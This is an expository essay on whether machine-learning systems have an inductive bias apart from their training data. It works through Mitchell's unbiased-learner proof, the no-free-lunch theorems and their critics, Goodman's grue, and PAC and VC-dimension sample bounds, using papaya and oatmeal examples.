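# Whether machine-learning systems have an inductive bias of their own, independent of their training data

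## What is inductive bias, and what is being claimed about it?

Inductive bias is anything, apart from agreement with the training examples, that makes a machine-learning system generalise one way rather than another. In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples instead of having a person write it. The examples almost never cover every case the rule will be applied to, so the program has to go beyond them, and there is always more than one way to do that. People often describe the resulting systems as products of their training data. Inductive bias is the main reason to doubt that description, or at least to ask what it means.

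### Learning from examples

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the learning problem with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to pick out the good ones at the market. The newcomer notes the colour and softness of some papayas, then tastes them and records whether each is tasty. Each tasted papaya is a training example, "tasty" or "not tasty" is its label, and the whole collection is the training set. The newcomer needs to derive a predictor from this set, which is a rule that takes the colour and softness of any papaya and returns a label. Generalisation means labelling untasted papayas correctly.

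A rule can fit the training set and still predict badly on new examples. Suppose a rule gives every papaya already tasted its recorded label and calls every other papaya not tasty. It makes no mistakes on the training set, but if half the island's papayas are tasty, it is wrong about half the fruit in the market. Another learner has to draw a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness and call everything inside it tasty. Its rule may also fit every training example, but it will give very different answers about the untasted papayas. The training examples give no grounds for choosing between the two rules.

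### How a neural network learns

Most prominent AI systems today are neural networks. A network's architecture is its fixed wiring, meaning how many units it has, how they are arranged in layers, and which units feed which. A tiny network for papayas might take in two numbers, pass them to four intermediate units, and combine the results into one output. Every connection has a weight, which multiplies the number passing along it, and every unit adds an offset (also called a "bias", though it is different from inductive bias). The papaya network has 17 of these adjustable numbers; large language models have billions. The architecture determines which functions the network can express, and the weights and offsets determine which of those functions it computes.

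The weights need values before training starts. Engineers usually draw them at random, on a scale suited to the architecture, and these starting values are called the initialisation. A newly initialised network already returns an answer for every papaya, but its answers are unrelated to taste.

Training then changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The most common loss, according to *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020), is the sum of the squared differences between output and label across the training examples. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this, often many thousands of times. A rule for updating the weights in this way is called an optimiser. Its settings include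 the step size, the number of examples used per step and when to stop, all of which affect the function that training produces.

Computers generate their "random" numbers from a starting value called the random seed. The seed determines a network's initial weights and usually also the order of the training examples. Repeating a run with the same seed produces the same network, apart from differences caused by hardware. With a different seed, the same data and architecture lead to different final weights, and sometimes to different answers on new cases.

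### Mitchell's definition, and two other things people call bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell introduced the term to machine learning in a 1980 paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. Dietterich and Kong, in *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, quote his definition, under which a bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalisation to another, apart from the requirement to fit the training examples exactly. This definition is broad enough to include the architecture, the optimiser, the initialisation and the stopping point.

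Definitions of inductive bias vary in breadth. Hellström and colleagues tie it to the choice of the space of functions that the learner searches, and propose "hyperparameter bias" for effects of the optimiser's settings. Mitchell's definition covers both. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, count even consistency with the examples as a bias. That is too broad for asking what a system gets from its data, because it puts the contribution of the data and the contribution of everything else under one name.

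In the news, "biased AI" nearly always refers to social bias, the unfair treatment of groups of people, rather than inductive bias. A loan system that turns down women because past loan officers did has a social bias learned from its data. If the bank's engineers restrict the system to linear rules, that restriction is an inductive bias, and it is not in itself unfair to anyone. The two kinds of bias can overlap, as in a loan system described by Hellström and colleagues that rejects an application whenever its confidence falls below a set threshold. Such a system may disadvantage groups with few members in the training data, since fewer examples normally mean more uncertainty. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025) notes some controversy over how much of the blame for discriminatory results belongs to algorithms and how much to data. That controversy is about fairness, but a system has an inductive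 bias even when its task, such as sorting papayas, doesn't affect any group of people.

Statisticians use "bias" for a kind of error. A learner's statistical bias at a point is its average prediction there, after training on many different training sets of the same size, minus the true value. Dietterich and Kong give the example of fitting straight lines to a sine wave, where the average line misses every bump. Unlike inductive bias, statistical bias therefore depends on the true values.

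Dietterich and Kong ran experiments with C4.5, an algorithm that builds decision trees. These trees ask a sequence of questions about one feature at a time, so they can only divide a two-feature chart with vertical and horizontal lines. Dietterich and Kong trained C4.5 on 200 training sets and counted the test points it got wrong more often than not. There were 297 such points out of 22,801 when the true boundary was a sloping line, 177 when it ran at 45 degrees, and none on a problem whose true boundaries were all vertical or horizontal. C4.5 had the same inductive bias in all three cases.

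### Restriction and preference

A restriction bias is an inductive bias that excludes some functions from the hypothesis class, the set of all functions the learner can output. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a program that learns which articles a user will read. There are 16 possible combinations of features, and the program can only use rules that join conditions with "and". This restriction lets it predict, after seeing five of the 16 combinations, that the user will skip an article that has the music feature and lacks the crime feature, even though it has seen no such article.

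A preference bias favours some expressible functions over others that fit the data equally well, without excluding any. Decision trees can represent any yes-or-no function of such features, so a tree learner generalises only because it favours small trees over large ones.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows how to replace a restriction with a preference. Someone who expects a roughly straight relationship could allow only straight lines, w₀ + w₁x, or could allow every power of x up to a high one and add a penalty to the loss, the sum of γʲwⱼ² over all the powers j, with γ greater than 1. The penalty is then far larger for a coefficient on x¹⁵ than for an equal coefficient on x. If the data lie on a line, many wiggly curves also pass through every point, but the penalty favours the line. If the data don't lie on a line, the model can still fit a curve.

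Restriction and preference correspond only loosely to architecture and optimiser. *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, a technical note, explains that whether a learner excludes a function or merely disfavours it describes the learner's behaviour, while whether the bias sits in the representation or in the search procedure describes its design. Wilson argues that an architecture can create preferences as well as exclusions. According to Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, the soft constraints inside a large neural network's hypothesis space matter more for inductive bias than the hard limits of that space. A network that can express almost any function may therefore still be strongly biased.

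### The learner as a function

To say exactly what "independent of the data" means, let S be the training set, a list of inputs with their labels, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Let A be the learner, the whole procedure of architecture, optimiser, initialisation (including the seed) and settings. A takes S and returns a predictor, A(S), which assigns a label to every possible input.

The trained system A(S) depends on the training set S, but the learner A does not. A specifies which predictor to return for every possible training set, and is fixed before any data arrive. In this sense, a learner's bias is independent of its training data.

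The claim allows the bias to depend on the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David say that the designer should ideally use prior knowledge about the task to choose the hypothesis class. The claim also leaves open how much difference the bias makes, which may be a great deal for one training set and very little for another. In practice, engineers also try several architectures on data before settling on one, so they may not fix the bias before seeing any data.

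Treating A and S separately lets us hold the data fixed and change the learner. Gordon and desJardins do this with toy blocks. The training set has two examples, a small blue cube that is stable on a table and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner that favours size and colour over shape may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not. A learner that uses only shape concludes that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both rules fit the two examples, but the first learner predicts that a small blue sphere will stay put, while the second predicts that it will roll.

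### The argument, step by step

The case against calling a trained system a mere product of its data runs as follows.

1. The training data do not settle the answers on cases outside them.
2. Trained systems answer on those cases anyway.
3. So something besides the data decides what they answer.
4. The architecture is part of that something.
5. So choosing an architecture tunes the inductive bias.
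6. So the trained system is not merely a product of its data.

Step 1 is a matter of logic. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe bowls of oatmeal by three two-valued features (temperature, colour and smell), which makes eight possible kinds of bowl. If each kind gets one of two labels, someone who has tasted six kinds can label the remaining two in four ways, all consistent with what they have tasted. Tasting another kind reduces the number of possible labelings, but only tasting all eight leaves just one. No training set will ever include every possible photograph or English sentence.

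Trained systems answer even when in doubt because people build them that way, but a designer could make one that abstains instead. A learner that admitted every possible function and favoured none would have to abstain on every new case, which is roughly what Mitchell proved in 1980.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but the "something" could be as trivial as a coin toss or a random seed. The argument so far does not show that it is systematic or that it helps.

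The claim about architecture is partly logical and partly empirical. Logically, a network cannot learn a function that its architecture cannot express. But large networks can express so many functions that this limit may hardly matter, and only experiments or a detailed mathematical analysis can settle whether the architecture also influences which of the functions that fit the data the network learns. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) lists architecture as one of seven sources of a deep network's inductive bias, alongside others such as the initialisation, the optimiser and the loss function, and how much architecture contributes has to be measured.

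If "tunes" only means "changes", step 5 follows from the fact that different architectures contribute differently to the bias. If it means that a designer can choose a particular bias and get it, step 5 makes a further empirical claim about how well engineers understand what they build.

The last step depends on what "merely a product of its data" means.

### Three readings of "merely a product of its data"

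The phrase may mean that the data alone determine the outcome, so that a given training set could have produced only one system. Steps 1 to 3 address this reading.

The claim that only the dataset matters often means that any reasonable learner would reach the same outcome. Someone who believes this can admit that silly learners exist, such as the rule that labels every untasted papaya as bad, and still hold that all the learners worth using give the same answers. Deciding whether this is true requires training different learners on the same data and comparing them, because logic alone cannot settle it.

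Or it may mean that all the specific content comes from the data. A learner restricted to rectangles starts with no information about papayas. The tasted fruit determines where the rectangle's edges fall in color and softness, but not its rectangular shape.

One of these readings can be true while another is false. If the data alone determined the outcome, every learner guided by the data would have to reach it, but learners might also agree for some other reason. The two block learners disagree about the blue sphere, even though the content of their rules, every colour and shape mentioned, came from the two examples.

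Learners can also agree more because of how they are built than because of what they have experienced. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe experiments in which rats readily learned to avoid a food that made them sick, but did not learn to avoid a food followed by an electric shock, even after repeated trials. They attribute this to something like built-in prior knowledge that food can cause nausea but not shocks. Rats built the same way would all keep eating the food despite the shocks.

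## Can a system learn from data with no inductive bias at all?

A system with no inductive bias can store and repeat its training examples, but it cannot answer for cases it has not seen. Mitchell proved this in his 1980 paper with little more than counting. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer used similarly simple counting to prove a more disputed result, that all learners do equally well on unseen cases when we average over every possible world.

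### Mitchell's proof

Mitchell considered learners that sort things into members and non-members of a class. Any rule for doing this picks out the subset of possible things that it counts as members. The learner has a language that can express some of these rules, but perhaps not all. Each training example eliminates the rules that misclassify it, and the remaining rules make up the version space.

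Suppose a learner describes papayas by five yes-or-no features: soft, yellow, heavy, fragrant and unspotted. That makes 2⁵ = 32 kinds of papaya. Suppose also that the learner can only use rules that join conditions with "and", such as "soft and yellow". Such a rule can require a feature, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3⁵ = 243 rules. (The lecture slides *Classification (Categorization)* give the general count as 3ⁿ + 1 for n features, where the extra one is a rule that nothing satisfies.)

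The first papaya has all five features and is tasty. This leaves 32 rules, because a surviving rule can only require or ignore each feature. The second papaya is soft and yellow but light, scentless and spotted, and it is also tasty. This rules out any rule that requires a certain weight, scent or lack of spots, which leaves four: "soft and yellow", "soft", "yellow", and the rule with no conditions, which labels every papaya tasty. All four label soft yellow papayas tasty. There are eight kinds of soft yellow papaya and the learner has seen two of them, so it can label the other six without choosing between the surviving rules.

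The learner gets this far on two examples because its language can describe very few of the possible sets of tasty papayas. The 32 kinds of papaya have 2³² subsets, about 4.3 billion, and any of these could be the set of tasty ones. The 243 "and" rules describe about one subset in 18 million. If the tasty papayas are those that are soft or yellow or both, no rule in the language is correct, and enough examples will rule out all 243, leaving the version space empty.

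Mitchell then removed the restriction by giving the learner an unbiased language that can express every subset. After the same two papayas, 2³⁰ rules remain, just over a billion. Nobody has tasted the soft, yellow, heavy, fragrant, spotted kind, for example.

1. Take any surviving rule that calls this kind tasty.
2. Change the rule's answer on this kind and leave all its other answers alone.
3. The new rule also picks out a subset of the papayas, so the language contains it.
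4. It gives the old answers on both tasted papayas, so it survives too.
5. The same change turns every surviving rule that calls this kind "not tasty" into one that calls it tasty.

The remaining rules therefore form pairs that differ only in how they classify this papaya, so exactly half of them classify it as tasty. More examples don't help, because even after examples of 31 of the 32 kinds, two rules remain, and they give opposite answers for the last kind.

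The learner can't classify unseen instances by letting the rules that fit the training data vote. Riddle (1998) points out in lecture notes that every vote would be tied, because half of those rules label any unseen instance positive and half label it negative. The learner could break the tie by favouring short rules, or rules that call few papayas tasty, but then it would have a preference bias.

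A large neural network comes close to having Mitchell's unbiased language, so it must generalise because it tends to learn some of the functions that fit the training data rather than others.

### Every learner averages one half

Unlike Mitchell's unbiased learner, which never guesses, the learners that Schaffer and Wolpert studied do. Schaffer proved in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance* (1994) that good performance in some learning situations comes with equally bad performance in others. Wolpert proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) that for any two learners, if situations are suitably weighted, each does better than the other on unseen cases in equally many situations. These and related results are known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

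Sterkenburg and Grünwald's oatmeal example is enough to work through the proof. Suppose someone has tasted six of the eight kinds of bowl and found none tasty. The remaining two, bowls 7 and 8, have the same temperature and colour but differ in smell. The table shows what share of these two bowls each of three learners gets wrong, for each of the four ways their tastes can turn out (T for tasty, N for not tasty).

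| True tastes of bowls 7 and 8 | Learner that guesses N, N | Learner that guesses N, T | Learner that guesses T, T |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, N | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| N, T | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| T, N | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| T, T | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The learner that guesses N, N predicts that the two untasted bowls will be like the six tasted ones, while the one that guesses T, T predicts the opposite. Both get half their guesses right on average, and so does any other learner. The averages would be the same whether or not the tasted bowls had been bad. Those six bowls could have turned out in 64 ways, each with four possible outcomes for the other two, so every learner also averages one half over all 256 labelings of the eight bowls.

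Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a version about prediction over time. Somebody eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each morning, from the earlier ones, whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 learners. Whatever a learner guesses, one of the two outcomes makes it right and the other makes it wrong, so each pattern of right and wrong guesses corresponds to exactly one history. Every learner is therefore right all three times in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in another three, and wrong every time in the remaining one.

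Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the general count. Let there be n possible inputs and k possible answers, and let the learner have seen the correct answers on m inputs. Then:

- exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations, because each of the n − m unseen inputs can take any of the k answers;
- at any one unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give each answer, because choosing the answer there leaves n − m − 1 inputs free.

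With k = 2, n = 8 and m = 6, this gives the four completions of the oatmeal table, two for each taste of bowl 7. Mitchell's even split is the same result for two answers and any number of inputs.

The theorem depends on how error is measured. Wolpert measures it only on inputs outside the training set, whereas most learning theory measures it over all inputs, so a learner gets credit for remembering what it has seen. The choice of error function also matters. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the error is the squared difference. A learner that always answers 0.5 has an error of 0.25 on every bowl, while one that answers 0 or 1 for each bowl averages 0.5. The first learner has a real advantage, but only because it never predicts whether a bowl is tasty.

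Engineers often choose between learners by cross-validation, which means setting aside part of the training data, training each candidate on the rest, and keeping the one that does best on the part set aside. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Both are fixed procedures for turning data into a predictor, so both count as learners, and the theorem gives them the same average performance, which is hard to believe. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation. He adds that the assumption behind this preference is very difficult to write down mathematically, although nobody disputes it.

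The same goes for fitting the training set. Wolpert proved in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that a priori reasoning alone cannot link a good fit on the training set to low error on other data. Anyone who trains a neural network by backpropagation therefore relies on an assumption about the physical universe.

### Two rules through the same three points

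Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which nearly everyone feels that one completion is right, whereas with only two labels the choice can look like a matter of luck. The example uses arithmetic modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19, so the only numbers are 0 to 18. An unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict its value at 0.

The natural guess is f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But another function also passes through all three points:

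f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

The product is zero when x is 4, 8 or 11, so f₂ agrees with f₁ at those inputs. At 0 the product is −352, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 19. In total, 19¹⁶ (about 288 quintillion) functions fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers at 0.

Both f₁ and f₂ belong to small families of functions, so family size alone does not favour f₁. There are 361 straight lines modulo 19, compared with 130,321 polynomials with powers of x up to the third, so a line is less likely to fit by chance. But the family of functions of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which includes f₂, also has 361 members. Ebtekar and colleagues built this second family around f₂ after seeing the data, but they argue that the two families are in exactly the same position if we set aside our intuitive preference for lines. A learner restricted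 to lines does well if the truth is f₁ and badly if it is f₂, and the reverse holds for a learner restricted to the other family.

If all functions are equally likely, those whose values at 4, 8 and 11 lie on a line still divide evenly over the possible answers at 0, even if the lines were chosen in advance. Choosing them in advance persuades only someone who already thought lines more likely than most functions. A preference for low powers of x is not always safe either. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function that rounds x down to a multiple of ten, which is easy to describe but which low-degree polynomials fit very badly.

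They also check whether standard statistical practice can do without a bias. A Bayesian statistician starts with degrees of belief and updates them on the data. If she begins with equal belief in every function, after the three observations she believes equally in all 19¹⁶ surviving functions and gives each answer at 0 a probability of 1/19, as before. A frequentist might instead pick a surviving function at random, test it on fresh data, and replace it with another if it fails. After enough attempts one will pass, but its outputs will still be random on every input that neither the training data nor the test covered.

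### Hume's bread and Goodman's emeralds

The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the philosophical version of this problem in 1748. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he asked why someone whom bread has nourished in the past should expect the next loaf to do the same. We can't prove this by logic, because there is no contradiction in the course of nature changing, or in something that looks just like snow tasting of salt. We can't prove it from experience either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, and using one to support that assumption is "going in a circle".

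Hume observed that infants and even animals learn from experience, and that a child who has burned a hand on a candle keeps away from candles afterwards. Since no infant could follow a subtle philosophical argument, he concluded that something other than reasoning leads the child to expect the same result again. In machine-learning terms, the child has an inductive bias that lets it generalize from a single example.

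The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1983) showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that assuming the future resembles the past is not enough to settle what to predict. He used the word "grue", which applies to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The first emerald examined after t will be green if the pattern of greenness continues, but blue if the pattern of grueness does. Goodman wrote, "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere," and objected that Hume had not explained which patterns people go on to project and which they ignore.

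The functions f₁ and f₂ are related in the same way as green and grue, since each continues a real pattern in the three observations. The oatmeal table also assumes that a given kind of bowl always tastes the same, yet knowing how six bowls taste doesn't help predict the other two. Goodman attributed the difference between green and grue to how people have used words to describe and anticipate the world. On this account, the bias is in the language, as it is with Mitchell's "and" rules.

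### Do the theorems assume that learning is impossible?

The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible worlds, giving each the same weight. Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law but argued that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Giving equal weight to all labelings of the oatmeal is the same as tossing a fair coin to decide the taste of each bowl, and six tosses of a fair coin carry no information about the seventh. On this view, the theorems show only that learning is impossible when the observed cases carry no information about the unseen ones.

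Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace the point to the logician George Boole, who noted in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, then past draws have no effect on what to expect next. They also cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who examined the assumption that all infinite sequences of two outcomes are equally likely. Someone who makes this assumption is certain, before seeing any data, that each outcome will occur half the time in the long run and that no computer program could generate the sequence. Schurz calls such a person strongly biased. The Bayesian with equal belief in every function has no inductive bias in the sense of favouring one generalisation, but she still has substantial opinions about the world.

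Wolpert had several replies. He averaged over the weightings themselves and found that as many weightings of worlds favour learner A over learner B as favour B over A. He also argued that anyone who uses a particular learner has to show that the real world suits it. In his 2020 chapter he adds that the theorems do not recommend equal weights, and that he uses them as a tool for comparing learners without assuming anything about the world.

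The formula behind the theorems supports this last point. Let d be the training set, h a function the learner might output and f a function that might be true. The probability of a given amount of error is a sum over all pairs of h and f, in which each pair contributes

P(h | d) × P(f | d) × M(f, h).

P(h | d) is the probability that the learner outputs h after seeing d, which depends only on the learner. P(f | d) is the probability that f is true given d, which depends only on the world. M(f, h) indicates whether guessing h when f is true produces a given amount of error. So a learner does well to the extent that it gives high probability to the functions that are likely to be true. Wolpert accepts that the real world is far from uniform, but this only changes P(f | d) and doesn't show that any particular learner matches it.

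Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that critics have conceded too much here. They argue that averaging over weightings raises the same problem again, because it gives every weighting equal weight. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to whole worlds. If the probabilities are degrees of belief, equal weights need a justification, because philosophers and statisticians long ago gave up the idea that equal belief is the rational default. If they are physical chances, nobody has explained what process draws a world at random. They therefore think Wolpert has to justify the equal weights, and that he has not done so.

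They seem to be right about the claim that all learners are equivalent. That claim depends on the equal weights, and there is no good reason to think those weights describe the real world. But even in a world with regular patterns, a learner needs a bias, because it has to favour the right patterns over others that fit its examples just as well. *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, part of a study of Occam's razor, draws the same conclusion about the preference for simple hypotheses. This preference can be useful only on some subset of all possible tasks, though one may argue that real-world tasks are such a subset.

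### No learner succeeds in every world

Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that doesn't depend on the equal weights. For every learner that maps data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well.

The same counting shows that every learner does no better than chance on some labeling that another learner gets entirely right. A learner's error rate on unseen cases averages one half over all labelings, so it must be at least one half on some labeling. A different learner that ignores its data and always outputs that labeling makes no mistakes there. The average is only a step in the arithmetic here, so the argument doesn't assume that the labelings are equally likely.

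The version of the no-free-lunch theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook counts errors over all inputs, including those already seen. If the training set covers at most half of the inputs, the learner's error on the rest, averaged over all possible labelings, is one half, so its average error overall is at least a quarter. Some labeling must therefore give it an expected error of at least a quarter, though another learner could learn that labeling well. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, as a result, standard methods such as choosing the rule with the fewest training errors need someone to supply a restricted set of rules, and their guarantees hold only relative to that set.

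A separate objection to the textbook proof is that its worst case spreads the inputs evenly, whereas real photographs and sentences cluster heavily. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reports this criticism and proves a version of the theorem for uneven inputs, using Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. When inputs cluster, a modest training set can cover most of what a learner will encounter, so memorising works better and unseen inputs matter less. However, clustering does not help the learner label the inputs that remain unseen.

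Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, reaches similar results without averaging. His learners watch an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and try to predict each next digit. A learner succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, its predictions are always right. Belot quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no learning machine can be the cleverest. If each digit of a sequence is the opposite of what a machine predicts, the machine is wrong every time. A second machine can succeed on that sequence and on every sequence the first machine succeeds on. It predicts the special sequence unless the data depart from it, and from then on it makes the same predictions as the first machine. The same construction then produces a sequence that the second machine gets wrong every time.

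Every learner also fails on far more sequences than it masters. When a learner masters a sequence, all its predictions after its last mistake are correct, so the digits up to that mistake determine the rest. There are only as many finite strings of digits as there are whole numbers, so a learner can master only countably many of the uncountably many infinite sequences, which leaves uncountably many on which it fails.

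A more lenient test lets a learner keep making mistakes as long as they become vanishingly rare. Each learner then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, but Belot shows that these sequences still form a "meagre" set. This means that if two players take turns adding digits to a sequence, the second player can keep the finished sequence out of the set, whatever the first player does.

Unlike Wolpert's results, Belot's do not imply that all learners are equally good. Putnam's second machine is strictly better than the first, because it learns every sequence the first one learns and one more. Learning methods can be improved, but no method is the best.

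Any learner that makes predictions about new cases therefore has some inductive bias, and that bias will be wrong for some world that another learner could handle. This result applies to learners whose only input is data. Many standard methods also take a hypothesis class as input, so whoever chooses the class supplies some of the bias.

### Which bias, how strong, and where it sits

A learner that tosses a coin to label every unseen bowl would satisfy these proofs, but with two possible labels it would be right only about half the time, whatever the correct labels are. If a network correctly labels 90 out of 100 new photographs as cat or dog, luck is not a credible explanation, so its bias must match something about the photographs. Good performance on new cases is therefore evidence of a systematic bias that suits the task, which the counting arguments alone do not provide.

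The inductive bias most commonly attributed to learning systems is a preference for simple functions, but this means little until someone says how to measure simplicity. In a language with a word for grue and none for green, the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue is shorter than the hypothesis that they are all green. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that, for any set of preferences, we can design a code that gives the favoured items the shortest descriptions, so that the preferences count as a simplicity bias. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) accordingly treats the simplicity bias attributed to modern networks as a substantive assumption about which models are good, with the choice of language as part of that assumption. Wolpert responds similarly to attempts to refute his theorems by favouring hypotheses with short computer programs. He says that these attempts assume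 a particular weighting of worlds, and that his theorems always allowed some learners to do better than others under a particular weighting.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that their count also applies to learning from past tasks, which seem like a natural source of the right bias.

The proofs also don't establish how strong the bias must be. The "and" rules let a learner label six new kinds of papaya after two examples, but they exclude nearly all of the 4.3 billion possible answers. A learner that excluded only half of them would also have a bias, but one so weak that it might need almost as many examples as there are kinds of papaya.

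Counting arguments also can't show where in a neural network the bias comes from. The proofs treat a learner as a map from training sets to predictors, regardless of how it works. Two networks that return the same predictor for every training set have the same bias, even if it comes from the architecture in one and the optimiser in the other.

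## How much bias does learning need, and what does too much cost?

In classical learning theory, a learner has a strong bias if its hypothesis class, the set of rules it can choose from, is small. A learner with a small class needs few training examples, but the class may contain no good rule for the task, and then more data will not help. This account works well for rules such as rectangles, which accept points inside a box, and "and" rules, which require several conditions to hold at once. It does not easily explain large neural networks, which can fit almost any set of labels and still predict well on new cases.

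### How many examples a finite class needs

Suppose a class H contains finitely many rules, one of which is always right. The training examples come independently from the same source as later cases, and the learner outputs any rule in H that fits all the training examples. A short calculation gives a sufficient number of examples.

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases.
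2. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability below 1 − ε. It gets m of them right with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × exp(−εm).
4. This chance is no greater than δ if m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Here m is the number of training examples, |H| is the number of rules in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. The user chooses ε, the error rate to tolerate, and δ, the acceptable risk that an unlucky training set leads to a worse rule. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of |H|, so a huge class can still need little data.

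If papayas are described by 20 yes-or-no features, there are 3²⁰ "and" rules, about 3.5 billion. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, adding ln(3²⁰), about 22, to ln(20), about 3, and dividing by 0.1 gives 250 examples. The same calculation for ten features, in lecture notes from Montana State University's *Computational Learning Theory*, gives 140, so doubling the number of features adds only 110 examples.

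A learner that allows every function needs far more examples. Twenty features make 1,048,576 kinds of papaya, so there are 2 to the power 1,048,576 ways to label them, and the formula gives about 7.3 million examples, seven times the number of kinds. That many examples is enough, but fewer might do. If all kinds are equally common, a learner that memorises its examples and guesses at random on the rest still needs about 1.7 million draws to get its error down to 10%. By then it has seen four-fifths of the kinds and has not generalised to the others.

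Singling out one function among all of them takes 1,048,576 bits, or yes-or-no answers, one for each kind of papaya, and each training label supplies at most one. Singling out an "and" rule takes about 32. Restricting the learner to "and" rules therefore replaces the information from more than a million labels.

### VC dimension

The rectangles on the papaya chart form an infinite class, so the formula above is no use for them. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this problem in 1971 by counting the different labelings a class can produce instead of the rules it contains. A class shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible labeling of those points. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it can shatter.

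*Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (Haussler, 1986) gives the example of rules that accept everything whose size lies in some interval. Given two objects of different sizes, an interval can include both, either one alone, or neither, so the class shatters them. Given three, no interval can include the smallest and the largest without the one in between, so the VC dimension is 2. For rectangles it is 4. Any rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest of five papayas on the chart also contains the fifth, so no rule in the class can call the fifth papaya alone not tasty.

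The VC dimension often, but not always, equals how many adjustable numbers a rule has, as it does here. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* mentions the sine curves sin(αx), which have a single adjustable number, α, and an infinite VC dimension. The right choice of α makes the curve wiggle fast enough to pass above or below any number of suitably placed points in any pattern.

Haussler proposed the VC dimension as a measure of inductive bias, with a lower dimension meaning a stronger bias. He applied it to the rules a learner will output for a given kind of task, which may be far fewer than the rules it can express, so his measure also captures some preferences among expressible rules. For example, suppose two learners both use "and" rules over n features. One keeps every condition that all the positive examples share, and Haussler's bound on the number of examples it needs grows at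 least in proportion to n. The other picks the shortest rule that fits the examples. If the correct rule has p conditions, this learner never outputs a rule with more than p, and its bound grows only with the logarithm of n.

Preferring short rules reduces the data a learner needs but increases computing time. Haussler proved that finding the shortest rule that fits is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. He therefore used a shortcut that repeatedly adds whichever condition rules out the most remaining negative examples. The resulting rules can be somewhat longer than necessary, but the bound on the number of examples needed is not much higher.

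The main result about VC dimension, the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, is that a class of yes-or-no rules has uniform convergence if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Uniform convergence means that, given enough examples, the training error of every rule in the class is probably close to that rule's true error, whatever source the examples come from. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε², where d is the VC dimension and ε is now the largest acceptable gap between training error and true error.

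A finite dimension is necessary for the same reason that learning needs a bias. If a class shatters 2m points, m examples leave the labels of the remaining points undetermined, and the no-free-lunch argument applies inside the class. If the dimension is infinite, this can happen for every m. However, the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source of examples. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* notes, a learner with an unrestricted class may still do well on the sources it encounters.

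### The price of a class that is too small

If the tasty papayas are again those that are soft or yellow or both, and all kinds are equally common, the best "and" rules, such as "soft" or the rule that calls everything tasty, misclassify a quarter of the papayas. A learner restricted to "and" rules cannot do better, even with a billion examples.

Learning theorists call this error of one quarter the approximation error, which is the true error of the best rule in the class. The estimation error is the extra error of the rule the learner actually chooses. The two add up to the learner's total error. More data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error. Enlarging the class can reduce the approximation error, but usually raises the estimation error for a given amount of data.

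The best class is often only a little larger than the one that fails. If the learner can join two "and" rules with "or", there are at most 3⁴⁰ combinations, so about 470 examples are enough, 220 more than for single "and" rules. The larger class contains the correct rule, so the approximation error drops from 25% to zero. Allowing every function would also bring it to zero, but would require millions of examples.

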